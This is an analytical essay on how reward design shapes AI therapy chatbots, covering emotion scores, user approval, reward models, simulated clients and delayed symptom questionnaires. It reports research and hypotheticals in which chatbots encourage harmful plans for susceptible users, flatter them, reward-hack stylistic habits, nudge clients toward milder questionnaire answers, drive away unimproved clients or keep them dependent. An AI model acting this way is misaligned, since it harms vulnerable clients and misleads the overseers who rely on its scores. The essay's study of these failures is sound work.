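A chatbot that keeps to the plan reminds the client that they agreed to leave the question open, and asks how strong his urge to wash is. It then asks him to put his hand against his cheek. After twelve minutes, it points out how much time has passed and that he is still at the table, and suggests touching the same handle tomorrow as homework.

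The emotion scores below are invented. A ten-point change is assumed to be worth one point under the rules of Qin and colleagues, and both chatbots are assumed to move the counseling forward with their third and fourth replies.

| Reply | Comforting: emotion | Comforting: points | Exposure: emotion | Exposure: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 40 | −1 |
| 2 | 75 | 1 | 30 | −1 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.5 + 2.5 | 40 | 1 + 0.5 |
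| 4 | 80 | 0 + 2.5 | 55 | 1 + 0.5 |
| Total | | 7.5 | | 1 |

Under RLVER, the comforting exchange earns 0.80 and the exposure exchange 0.55. Both designs reward comfort more, but for different reasons. RLVER's reward depends only on how Tom feels at the end, so exposure would earn more if he ended the conversation at 85. That could happen if his relief came quickly, but in his session on the doorknob down the hall, Tom's distress was 20 at the start and still 55 after fifty minutes. A session like that can go as planned and still leave him feeling worse than when he arrived.

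Qin and colleagues set the discount factor at 1 for conversations of up to 35 turns, so rewards at every step count equally. A counselor trained this way has a reason to accept an early drop in emotion for a later gain, but also to wait until Tom feels good before moving on. If the exposure chatbot used two more replies to raise his emotion to 85 and only then went through the last two stages, its total would rise from 1 to 7. The caps could also reward a counselor for upsetting a client and slowly consoling him. On the same assumed scale, a sudden 30-point fall in emotion lowers the total by 1, while three 10-point rises add 3.

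DELTA scores one reply at a time, so its training is myopic.

None of the three rewards counts what happens after the conversation. If Tom asks about his thumb again an hour later, as people caught in a reassurance loop tend to, the comforting chatbot keeps its 7.5 points and can earn them again.

These results depend on the character of the simulated person. A simulated Tom who badly wanted to be rid of his fear might feel proud when the chatbot declined to answer, and his score would rise. RLVER gives each simulated user a goal and a hidden intention, so a developer could write such a user. But the developer would then have decided in advance that exposure is right for him, and the chatbot would be trained on that decision through the simulator.

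### What models learn from users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies.

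In one experiment, users told a therapy chatbot about something they were tempted to do, such as take drugs, steal or hurt someone. They gave a thumbs up when the chatbot supported the temptation. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged users to act on their temptations and even advised them on how to do it. Each conversation had only one reply, so the chatbot could not have learned this behavior by planning ahead.

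Another setting from Williams and colleagues shows that counting later ratings doesn't solve the problem. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it is a fair illustration of how even later ratings can reflect the initial pleasure of smoking and be collected before its harms appear.

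Williams and colleagues say it would be unfair to assume that all therapy clients reward bad advice, so they made only some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the users' descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

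Such behavior is hard to find. If 2 percent of conversations involve a susceptible user, a developer who reads 50 at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing none. The models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change either. Adding safety examples to the training data improved those scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but the therapy chatbot still learned harmful replies from the borderline cases that got through.

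The researchers ran these experiments on models that are small by current standards, with simulated users they had instructed to reward bad behavior. The results show what training does if a few clients give such ratings, but not how often real clients give them. The earlier cases give some reason to expect that a few would. For example, a man looking for permission to drink would probably give a thumbs up to a counselor who granted it.

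### When psychologists supply the ratings

Instead of using clients' ratings, a developer could ask clinicians to judge each reply. Clinicians know why Tom's question should stay open, but they cannot read the hundreds of thousands of replies that training produces. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the clinicians' judgments.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this approach for counseling. Their reward model gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a psychologist is to prefer one to the other. If *s* is that difference, the probability is

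1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*s*)

so a reply that scores one point higher would win about 73 percent of the time. They then trained a counselor to maximize the score for 200 steps and regularly tested it on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations.

The reward model's score kept rising, while the MindEval score reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure, or while making it worse. Almost no replies began with "Okay" at the start of training, but about 60 percent did by the end. The counselor also asked several questions at once, offered menus of options, restated clients' words at length and lectured them on how techniques work. Each of these habits can be harmless on its own, but a client who gets all of them in every message would soon find the replies formulaic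 and impersonal.

Training on longer conversations did not prevent this. In a second experiment, the counselor wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average of their scores. MindEval scores again rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with about 15,000 examples in which replies with the bad habits lost did not help either, because the counselor developed new bad habits.

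Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, another language model looked for habits that the reward seemed to encourage and wrote a penalty for each. Toward the end of training, the counselor trained with these penalties averaged 3.84 on MindEval, compared with 3.39 without penalties. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmark, but the advantage remained when a different model graded it.

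The decline was mostly in style, with the largest drop in how natural the replies sounded and only a slight drop in clinical accuracy. The study shows that even expert judgments become unreliable once a system trains against an imitation of them, but it does not show that the counselor learned to avoid hard steps. The remedy could also weaken exposure therapy, because several penalties were for explaining at length why a technique works. Such explanations are often padding, but Ruth needed one before she would climb the stairs.

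### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Experiments with people support part of the concern about AI replies that please users. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in the United States. The researchers gave the same model, a version of GPT-4o, different instructions. A sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views, a neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging version questioned users' reasoning.

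In the main study, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which agreeing with the user could do some damage.

| When people answered | What they reported | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
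|---|---|---|
| After each conversation | Feeling understood, helpfulness, mood, intention to follow the advice | Higher |
| After each conversation | Certainty about their own view | No clear difference |
| Each week | Preference for advice from close friends and family over the AI | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale |
| During the three weeks | Satisfaction with social life | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 |
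| During the three weeks | Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| At the end | Feeling understood by other people; intellectual humility | No clear difference |

A developer who trained on the ratings after each conversation would choose the sycophantic version every time. The later measures don't support that choice, and social satisfaction was slightly lower with the sycophantic version. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. In a separate study of 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that getting someone close to them to understand would take slightly more effort.

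The differences are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation for social satisfaction, which the researchers had registered as an exploratory measure. The figures also compare one chatbot with another, so they don't establish that people would have been happier without any. The sycophantic version's effect on emotional well-being did not differ from that of the neutral or the challenging version. These results don't support making AI counselors argue more, and the record of confrontational counseling is a good reason not to try.

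Dropout does not explain the results, since 84 percent of those with a chatbot completed all twelve conversations, with no significant difference between versions. But the participants were paid volunteers, not clients with a disorder, and nobody asked them to do anything frightening. The study is evidence about advice and friendship, and does not show whether a client whose chatbot excuses her from exposure would be worse off three weeks later, though research on reassurance and avoidance suggests she would.

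Another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice. The others chose versions that didn't simply agree with them, so a rating system that assumes all users want praise would misjudge nearly half of them.

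### Simulated clients who give in too easily

Real clients sometimes remain distressed, but Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) found in *PSI-Bench* that simulated clients with depression rarely do. They compared 14 simulators with conversations in which people had talked about depression, and sorted each message by whether the speaker was stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it or showing real change. In the human conversations, the share of messages in the first category stayed above 40 percent throughout the first sixteen turns. The simulated clients moved out of that category by about the third turn, and their negative feelings were giving way to positive ones by the fourth.

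The human conversations were partly acted and partly crowdsourced, so they are an imperfect standard, and people in real treatment may be even slower. The simulated clients were talking to an AI counselor, which might have sped them up, but the pattern was the same with a different AI counselor. Twenty mental health professionals' judgments of which simulators were more realistic largely matched the benchmark's results.

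*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng et al., 2026) traces the problem to how developers build simulated clients. A typical simulator receives the client's whole history at once and treats all of it as equally easy to talk about. The history may include the belief "I'm worthless" but not where it came from or what keeps it going, so the simulated client has no reason to hold on to it.

Their alternative gives the client a trust level, which runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5, and each memory has a minimum level at which the client will disclose it. Early on, a client will mention trouble getting out of bed, but may need a level of, say, 3.5 before describing a childhood rejection. A good reply usually adds 0.25, so the counselor needs four good replies to get from 2.5 to 3.5, and one serious mistake can take away 0.5. If the counselor asks too soon, the client gives short answers, changes the subject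 or pushes back. In the researchers' tests on 40 clinical situations, these simulated clients were more realistic than those from earlier simulators.

A reward based on the client's emotions is much less useful when the client is overly agreeable. Several of these projects use a training method that generates a group of replies to the same message and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose four replies to a guarded client earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The best reply is 0.4 above the average of 0.5. An agreeable client might give the same replies 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96, so the best is only 0.01 above average, a difference that is probably noise. Session ratings have the same ceiling effect, but the consequences are worse here because the original version of the method divides each reply's difference from the average by the spread of the group's rewards. After that division,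 the 0.01 difference counts for about as much as the 0.4 difference.

Cooperative simulated clients also make tests too generous. Qin and colleagues tested 19 AI counselors with cooperative and resistant simulated clients, and all 19 got higher SRS scores on the benchmark with the cooperative ones. MeChat scored 3.16 with resistant clients and 6.50 with cooperative ones, while GPT-5.4's score rose only from 9.34 to 9.65. Qin and colleagues argue that GPT-5.4 and other general-purpose models scored high by avoiding anything that might provoke resistance, though GPT-5.4 may have been better at handling it. The general-purpose models mostly explained things and asked questions, and their clients stayed cooperative in more than 70 percent of turns.

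That is a serious possibility, because a client who never hears a difficult request has nothing to resist. The researchers also say that CBT practitioners' ratings contradict the automatic scores. But the practitioners rated only counseling models and versions of the researchers' system, not the general-purpose models on their own, so their ratings do not settle the question.

Making simulated clients tougher will not automatically produce better counselors. Wang and colleagues found that moderately demanding users sometimes led to better results than the most demanding ones. If every reply to a guarded client fails, the rewards are all the same, just as they are when every reply succeeds, so the counselor can't learn from them which replies are better. Even realistic simulated clients, like those in PatientAct, provide feedback only on trust. A counselor could learn from that feedback how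 to get Tom to talk about the doorknob, but not whether touching it helps him.

### The case for rewarding empathy

Developers who reward AI counselors based on clients' feelings during a conversation have a good argument, because empathy is part of the treatment. Counselors' empathy, early validation and a good therapeutic alliance are each associated with better results or less dropout, although nobody knows how much of this is causal.

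The history of addiction treatment also supports paying attention to clients' reactions. Confrontational counselors dismissed clients' complaints and could have learned a great deal from honest ratings after each session. An AI counselor that ignores clients' reactions could repeat that mistake with many more people.

Training a model on users' emotional reactions can also teach it more than flattery. When Wang and colleagues made their model reason about the user before replying, it was more likely to respond to the user's particular situation. Without that step, it tended to use stock phrases like "I'm here for you".

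The weak point in this argument is the assumption that an empathic reply makes people feel better at once. Frank's counselor was being empathic when she got him to talk about the night he couldn't drive his daughter to the hospital. His mood score would probably have dropped, while his score for feeling understood might have risen. A reward for empathy should therefore be based on how understood the client feels, but RLVER and the rules of Qin and colleagues base it on mood.

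### What immediate feedback can teach

Some effects of a reply are immediate, and the client's reaction is the best evidence of them. If a client writes "What do you mean?", the reply was unclear. If he answers a joke about germs with "Forget it", the joke hurt him. Turn-level rewards, which score each reply separately, can teach an AI counselor to write plainly, match the client's tone, and notice offense while there is still time to apologize. They also make it possible to trace a problem to the reply that caused it.

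A rating at the end of the conversation can reflect qualities that emerge over several replies. Tom can say whether the chatbot kept to the subject he cared about, whether it rushed him, and whether he felt understood by the end. He may rate a conversation well because of how the chatbot dealt with the joke, which a score for that one reply would have missed. But one rating covers twenty replies, so training needs many conversations to find out which replies mattered.

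Developers could make both kinds of feedback more useful by asking clients narrower questions than how they feel. Tom could say whether he understood the reason for the exercise, whether anything had offended him, and whether he still wanted to continue the plan. He might answer all three favorably even with an emotion score of 30. The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that an AI counselor could learn to game these answers too, by pressing clients to say yes or by proposing only plans that nobody would mind, so its proposals would still need a separate check.

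A client's reactions during a conversation may not show whether a hard step was worth taking. A third chatbot might have Tom spend the same twelve minutes looking at pictures of infected skin, which would frighten him just as much but have nothing to do with his prediction about the sink. His emotion score would fall to 30 and recover to 55, as it did in the café. If this chatbot is as clear and kind as the one that guided the café exercise, he may also give them the same rating. Training would then treat the useful exercise and the useless one as equally good, and would prefer the comforting chatbot to both. A million more such ratings would give a very precise estimate of how clients feel at the end of each conversation, but would not show which clients can open a restroom door in the spring.

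## Symptom questionnaires as a delayed reward for therapy chatbots

A developer could reward a chatbot for improvements in clients' symptom scores weeks later, so that it learns from their recovery rather than their mood during a conversation. If Ruth's GAD-7 score falls from 11 to 6 over twelve weeks, the reward is 5. If it rises to 13, the reward is −2. Training would favor the kinds of replies given to clients who improved. It would reward comforting answers only if those clients were less anxious weeks later, and would also reward Tom's uncomfortable twelve minutes in the café if they helped him.

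### What therapy chatbots learn from now

There seems to be no published account of a deployed chatbot trained on symptom scores collected weeks later. The nearest candidate is Ash, an American app. Its maker, Slingshot AI, says in *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* that Ash uses reinforcement learning to improve from "immediate and longer-term signals". Tech Brew (2025) describes the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, based on users' interactions with the app. Neither account mentions a symptom questionnaire. A longer-term signal could also be whether users return the following week, which would reward the chatbot when users still need it.

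Researchers have mostly had a person or another language model judge the chatbot's conversations. Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, trained a small model on artificial therapy transcripts and had a language model score its sessions with simulated patients. He had considered using such scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, but gave up after repeated training failures, partly because the rewards were too uneven to learn from. Researchers at Stanford used reinforcement learning with rewards for clinical skill and safety. In both projects, feedback came from the conversation rather than from a client's life afterwards.

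### Trials that measured symptoms

Researchers do use symptom scores to test finished chatbots. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* studied Therabot, which their team had trained on expert-curated mental health dialogues. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot (106) or a waiting list (104). *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 users of Ash. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that 263 adults with social anxiety in Sweden took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioral therapy, and that some of them received weekly feedback on their homework from an AI model.

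| | Therabot | Ash | Swedish course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Waiting list | None | Human feedback, no feedback, or waiting list |
| Questionnaire | PHQ-9 | PHQ-9 | Social Phobia Inventory (0 to 68) |
| Average fall with AI | 6.1 points at 4 weeks, 7.9 at 8 | 4.7 at 6 weeks, 5.3 at 10 | About 12 |
| Average fall in comparison group | 2.6 at 4 weeks, 4.2 at 8 | No comparison | About 14 with human feedback |
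| People lost | 7 of 210 | Excluded from the analysis | Not reported |

The Therabot trial is good evidence that using the chatbot for a month or two is better than waiting. Anxiety also fell more with Therabot (*d* = 0.84 at four weeks), on a questionnaire other than the GAD-7. But people on a waiting list get no daily attention and have little reason to expect improvement, so the trial can't show how much Therabot's methods contributed. Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them, so an unsupervised version might do worse. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Heinz says that critical work remains before generative AI can treat people.

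The Ash study is much weaker. Hull works for Slingshot AI, and another of the researchers sits on its advisory board. They began with 1,808 user records but analyzed only people who had filled in at least one later questionnaire, which leaves out anyone who quit the app at once. Even in this selected group, 48 percent hardly improved. Hull and colleagues argue that the average improvement was larger than published estimates of natural recovery and of the placebo effect of digital treatments. However, people on the Therabot waiting list improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks, only about a point less than Ash users did in ten. The two groups may have differed in many ways, but the comparison shows that improvement without a control group is weak evidence that a treatment works.

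The Swedish researchers also tested the effect of expectations by misleading half of the feedback recipients about whether a human or an AI had written their feedback. About three in four participants had expected a human to help them more, but neither the real author nor the supposed one made a measurable difference to their later symptoms, so these expectations were a poor guide to the outcome. But if the groups were equal in size, about 88 people received AI feedback and 88 human feedback, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. A licensed psychologist also checked the AI's feedback before it was sent, although it needed no changes. Stockholm University gives no scores for the people who took the course without feedback, so it is unclear how much either kind of feedback added to the course's effect.

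In all three studies, researchers used the scores to evaluate a finished system. Using them to train a system raises harder problems, the first of which is how far into the future to count rewards.

### A twelve-session example

Suppose Ruth has twelve weekly sessions with a chatbot, and a developer converts her weekly symptom questionnaires into reward points for the chatbot. If the chatbot comforts her, it gets 1 point every week. If it guides her through exposure, it gets −1 point in each of the first four weeks, while the stairs still frighten her, and 3 points in each of the remaining eight. Over the twelve weeks, the chatbot would get 12 points for comfort and 20 for exposure.

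Whether training favors exposure depends on the discount factor γ, which is applied once per session here. The table shows each approach's value at the first session.

| γ | Comfort | Exposure | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 1.0 | −1.0 | Comfort |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | Comfort |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | Comfort |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 7.8 | Exposure |
| 1 | 12.0 | 20.0 | Exposure |

Exposure earns 2 points less than comfort in each of the first four sessions and 2 points more in each of the last eight. The two are therefore equal when

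1 + γ + γ² + γ³ = γ⁴ + γ⁵ + … + γ¹¹

Dividing both sides by the left-hand side gives 1 = γ⁴ + γ⁸, so γ⁴ is about 0.618 and γ is about 0.89. Training favors exposure when γ is above that value. If the developer discounts at every reply instead, and each session has forty replies, the threshold is about 0.997, so even a discount factor of 0.99 would favor comfort.

A fixed horizon can cause the same problem even without discounting. Both approaches have earned 8 points after eight sessions, so a system that plans only six sessions ahead will choose comfort. A myopic learner will choose comfort every week and never reach the sessions in which exposure earns more.

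Dropout works much like discounting, because a client who has left earns no more points. Suppose nobody leaves the comforting chatbot, but 5.6 percent of the remaining clients leave the exposure chatbot after each session. By the twelfth session, nearly half of the exposure chatbot's clients have left, and both chatbots average about 12 points. Even without discounting, training would then not favor the exposure chatbot, though it would still be much better for the clients who stayed.

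Using a single questionnaire at week twelve simplifies the choice. Discounting shrinks the reward for both approaches by the same proportion, so exposure earns the higher return at any γ above zero if it gives Ruth a better final score. But the developer has only one score for judging all twelve sessions.

### The statistical cost

Symptom scores vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to treatment. Ruth might get a promotion in week ten or lose her father in week eleven. In the Therabot trial, individual changes in PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points in both groups. To compare two versions of a chatbot, a developer needs roughly this many clients for each version:

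*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to the usual 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80 percent power, or a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference.

| True difference in PHQ-9 points | Clients needed per version |
|---|---|
| 3.5 (Therabot compared with waiting, at 4 weeks) | 46 |
| 2 | 141 |
| 1 | 565 |
| 0.5 | 2,260 |

Heinz and colleagues had more than enough people to show that Therabot was better than waiting. During training, however, developers usually compare two slightly different versions of the same chatbot, and a one-point difference between them would be large. If 30 percent of clients never return the last form, a developer who wants 565 scores per version must start with about 800 clients for each.

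Much of the reward would also be for improvement that would have happened anyway. Over eight weeks, people on the Therabot waiting list improved more than half as much as Therabot's users. Part of that was probably natural recovery, and part regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a client's PHQ-9 score is usually about 12 and she downloads the app in a bad week when it is 16, she will probably improve by four points whatever the chatbot does. A developer can reduce this problem by randomly assigning clients to different versions of the chatbot, or by predicting each client's natural recovery from her first score and rewarding only improvement beyond that. Either way, the ordinary ups and downs of clients' lives will still affect their scores.

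Then the developer has to divide the credit among hundreds of replies. Therabot's users sent 260 messages on average, and Ash users' conversations came to 633 messages each. If Therabot's 3.5-point advantage over waiting came equally from 260 replies, each would contribute about 0.013 points, and detecting the effect of one would take about three million clients per version. Training can combine evidence from every occasion on which a chatbot declined to reassure someone, rather than test each reply separately. But it credits every reply a client received for her improvement, including the bad ones. If Ruth recovers after twelve weeks, training will slightly reinforce the reply that told her on a weak day that it certainly wasn't her heart. Correcting that mistake requires data from many other clients, including some who got the same reply and did worse.

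Waiting for symptom scores would also slow training. Baldo and colleagues trained their counselor for 200 steps, each using new conversations. If each step required a twelve-week wait for scores, training would take 46 years. A developer could instead use stored conversations whose outcomes are already known, and a large app might have hundreds of thousands of them. But those conversations cannot show how clients would have responded to replies the old chatbot never gave. If it always reassured people, for example, its records contain no evidence about what happens when a chatbot declines to reassure them.

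### When only the outcome counts

A system can learn bad habits even when its outcome scores are perfectly accurate. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model on three simulated tasks: reviewing requests for medication refills, diagnosing acute illness and adjusting doses. These tasks resemble therapy in structure. The model starts with an incomplete picture of a patient, asks questions, each of which carries a small penalty, and then chooses an action. A program that knows the patient's true condition scores the action.

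When the model was rewarded only for the outcome, its average score often rose while its way of working got worse. It tended to decide too soon, sometimes after a single question, because this took few questions and worked well enough in common cases. In one simulated emergency involving abdominal pain, the best strategy was to collect four findings before starting treatment, but this model acted after one.

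Murphy and Saenz also tried a dense reward, which gives feedback at intermediate steps. The model earned extra credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. On the diagnostic task, this version did better across three training runs and avoided the collapse on high-risk cases that they saw with the outcome-only reward. However, the test set for this task contained only two high-risk cases. In the dosing task, the model asked too few questions when the extra credit was too small and too many when it was too large.

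A therapy chatbot rewarded only for a lower GAD-7 score could learn a comparable shortcut, such as advising Ruth to avoid anything that makes her heart race. The outcome-only model learned bad habits even though its scores were exact and arrived at the end of a short conversation, so there is little reason to expect better behavior from a chatbot trained on noisy scores that arrive weeks later.

Dense rewards are harder to design for therapy. In these simulations, a program has access to every patient's condition, so it can calculate how much a question reduces uncertainty. A developer has no way to calculate how much closer to recovery Ruth is after a particular reply, and would have to use a rough substitute, such as a weekly questionnaire or a clinician's opinion.

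### What a chatbot could gain by influencing the score

A chatbot trained on clients' later questionnaire answers is rewarded for anything that improves those answers, whether or not the client has recovered. Staff under pressure to meet recovery targets have found some ways to improve scores without recovery. A chatbot could learn these too, without planning or understanding anything, because training reinforces whatever happened to come before a better score.

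A chatbot rewarded for lower symptom scores could change how clients answer the questionnaire. Suppose that over several weeks it tells Ruth that everyone feels on edge now and then, and that what she calls "nearly every day" is really "several days". If she then marks four of the seven GAD-7 questions one step lower, her score falls by 4 points, which the English services count as a reliable improvement. Reading the conversations might not show whether the chatbot manipulated her, since a good therapist might also tell Ruth that some anxiety is normal. The risk is greater when the chatbot, or the app around it, also collects the scores, as in the Ash study, where the questionnaires were part of the app.

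A chatbot could also influence which clients answer the questionnaire. Just as average session ratings rise when unhappy clients leave, average improvement rises when clients who aren't getting better leave without completing a final form. A chatbot could therefore raise its reward by being a little curt with those clients so that they leave. To counter this, the developer can count a missing form as no improvement, as the English services count a missing score as no recovery. The chatbot can then raise its reward by getting people to complete the form, which is better but still not the same as helping them.

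Finally, the system could earn more reward by keeping clients in need of help. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI therapist for OCD with this incentive. Its reward is learned from people's choices between transcripts of professional therapy, not from symptom scores. Therapists often begin exposure by asking a client to delay a ritual for about a minute, then lengthen the delay. People will tend to prefer transcripts in which the client manages the first short wait, because it is a step toward recovery, so the learned reward gives points for the wait itself. A cured client no longer needs the AI therapist and earns it no more points, so it may earn the most by asking for one-minute waits indefinitely.

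The mathematical model in the paper shows how this can happen even when recovery earns a far higher reward than a single short wait. Suppose one short wait is actually worth −1 to Tom, because it is unpleasant and has no benefit of its own, and recovery is worth 20. The learned reward correctly assigns 20 to recovery but assigns +1 to the short wait. After a recovery, it takes the system 50 steps on average before it can start on another client.

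| What the system does | True value per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the short wait with Tom | −1 | 1 |
| Helps Tom recover, then starts on someone else | (−1 + 20) ÷ 52 = 0.37 | (1 + 20) ÷ 52 = 0.40 |

A system that maximizes its learned reward over the long run will keep Tom at the first step, which is the worst possible result for him. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their model, even a slight tendency to reward steps toward a goal as if they were the goal causes this if reaching the goal is valuable enough and the chance to do so is rare enough. They acknowledge that a well-meaning company would notice an AI therapist behaving like this and fix it, but they worry that the therapist might then settle on another step that nobody had thought to check.

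Symptom scores can avoid part of this trap if the developer penalizes rises as well as rewarding falls. Suppose a client's PHQ-9 scores are 18, 14, 17 and 10. The chatbot receives 4, −3 and 7 points, a total of 8, which equals her overall improvement. If the developer rewards each fall and ignores the rise, the total is 11, and the chatbot would score higher by letting her relapse and helping her again than by helping her once. The calculation needs an adjustment when later rewards are discounted, and Marklund and colleagues cite work from 1999 on how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Such methods avoid rewarding repeated relapses, but they don't prevent a chatbot from gaining reward by changing how the client fills in the form.

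### The case for myopic training and its price

Myopic training gives each reply only its own immediate reward, which removes the incentive for strategies that raise reward only later. A chatbot gains nothing in week two by changing how Ruth will answer in week twelve, or by making sure that she still needs it in the spring. The developer therefore doesn't have to detect such strategies, which is a considerable advantage when the manipulation could consist of a hundred remarks that each look harmless.

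In the OCD example, once Tom has managed one short wait, a far-sighted system does not help him recover because recovery would end its steady reward of 1 point per step. A myopic system does help him recover, because recovery earns 20 points immediately and another short wait earns only 1. Real recovery takes many steps, so whoever sets the reward would also have to score a two-minute wait above a one-minute wait, and so on up to the day when Tom goes home without washing.

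A myopic chatbot depends entirely on the quality of its immediate reward. If the reward is how Ruth feels, the chatbot will choose comfort at every session. Myopia also does not prevent manipulation that works immediately. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval learned to encourage harmful plans, even though its conversations lasted only one reply.

If experts provide the reward instead, the chatbot will learn their mistakes. For years, exposure therapists thought a session should continue until the client's fear fell. A myopic chatbot trained on their judgments would have learned this rule, and later symptom scores could not have corrected it. A system trained on outcomes might in principle have discovered that clients who stopped earlier did just as well. This is the best argument for delayed rewards, but such training is hard to do when detecting a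 one-point difference in symptom scores takes more than a thousand clients.

A developer can't avoid the choice by attaching Ruth's week-twelve score to each reply and setting γ to 0. Her score would still depend on everything the reply led to, including any change in how she fills in the form. Setting γ to 0 keeps training from rewarding these later effects only if the reward is determined before they occur.

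For now, the case for myopic training with a well-informed judge seems stronger than the case for delayed rewards. Delayed rewards are slow, require enormous numbers of clients, and encourage some kinds of manipulation that are hard to detect. But no one appears to have compared the two methods with real therapy clients, so this judgment is based on incentives and arithmetic.

### Possible compromises

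The simplest compromise is to keep symptom scores out of training and use them only to evaluate the result. A developer could train a chatbot on clinicians' judgments, then randomly assign clients to the old or new version and compare their PHQ-9 scores after three months. The chatbot would have little opportunity to learn how to influence the answers. But if the developer tests many versions and always keeps the best, this selection becomes a slower form of training on those scores. Also, with 565 clients per version, the best-scoring of ten equally good versions will look about 0.4 points better than average by chance, so the developer would need to test it again with new clients before trusting the result.

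Independent assessors could make the scores harder to influence. Someone who doesn't know which version of the chatbot Ruth used could interview her, ask for examples, and perhaps watch her climb a flight of stairs. A chatbot that had only taught her to choose milder answers would then score badly. Interviews cost much more than questionnaires, though, and an assessor may still miss the problem if Ruth believes that avoiding stairs is a normal preference.

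Following clients up after they stop using the chatbot would help detect dependence. Neither chatbot study did this properly. Therabot's users could still use it until the eight-week questionnaire, and 43 percent of the Ash users still had sessions between weeks seven and ten. Three-quarters of the Ash users said it came to mind when they were distressed or confused, which could mean that they had learned to apply its advice on their own or that they had come to rely on it. A follow-up three months after access ends could help distinguish the two, because people who had learned something should do better than people who had only relied on the app. But more clients will have stopped answering by then, and it would be wrong to cut off someone who still needs help just to get a cleaner measurement.

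Another option is to have a judge, either a person or another model, score each step by how useful she expects it to be in the long run. Training treats that score as the step's entire reward, so the chatbot doesn't have to look ahead. Sebastian Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind proposed this method in 2025 and called it MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". A clinician could approve the stairwell exercise immediately and disapprove of a tenth identical one-minute wait for Tom. In the researchers' test environments, none of which involved therapy, MONA prevented forms of multi-step reward hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. The drawback is that the chatbot will not find a good long-term strategy unless the judge can recognize that its steps are useful.

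Training a language model against a demanding automated grader can improve its clinical skills. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a model using simulated patients and a language model that graded each conversation against a clinical rubric. Psychiatrists then played patients in 60 pairs of conversations, one with the trained model and one with the original. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, preferred the trained model in 77 percent of the pairs. They saw the largest gains in history-taking and no clear gain in fostering the relationship, but the psychiatrists who played the patients reported better rapport with the trained model. The trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original, and in simulated interviews it still left out at least one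 critical question 61 percent of the time. Because the grade covered whole conversations rather than each step, and intake interviews are not treatment, the study can't show whether an automated grader can predict which replies will help someone recover.

The developer could use delayed scores to check that foresight. After reading each client's first few conversations, clinicians could record how much they expect the client to improve, and the developer could compare those predictions with independent assessments months later. If clients whose chatbot earned high approval do no better than the rest, the developer needs to change the clinicians' instructions or replace the clinicians. People should make those changes and be able to explain them. If software automatically retrained the judge to predict PHQ-9 scores, the judge would start to approve of replies that merely persuade clients to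 choose milder answers, and a myopic chatbot would learn to give those replies.
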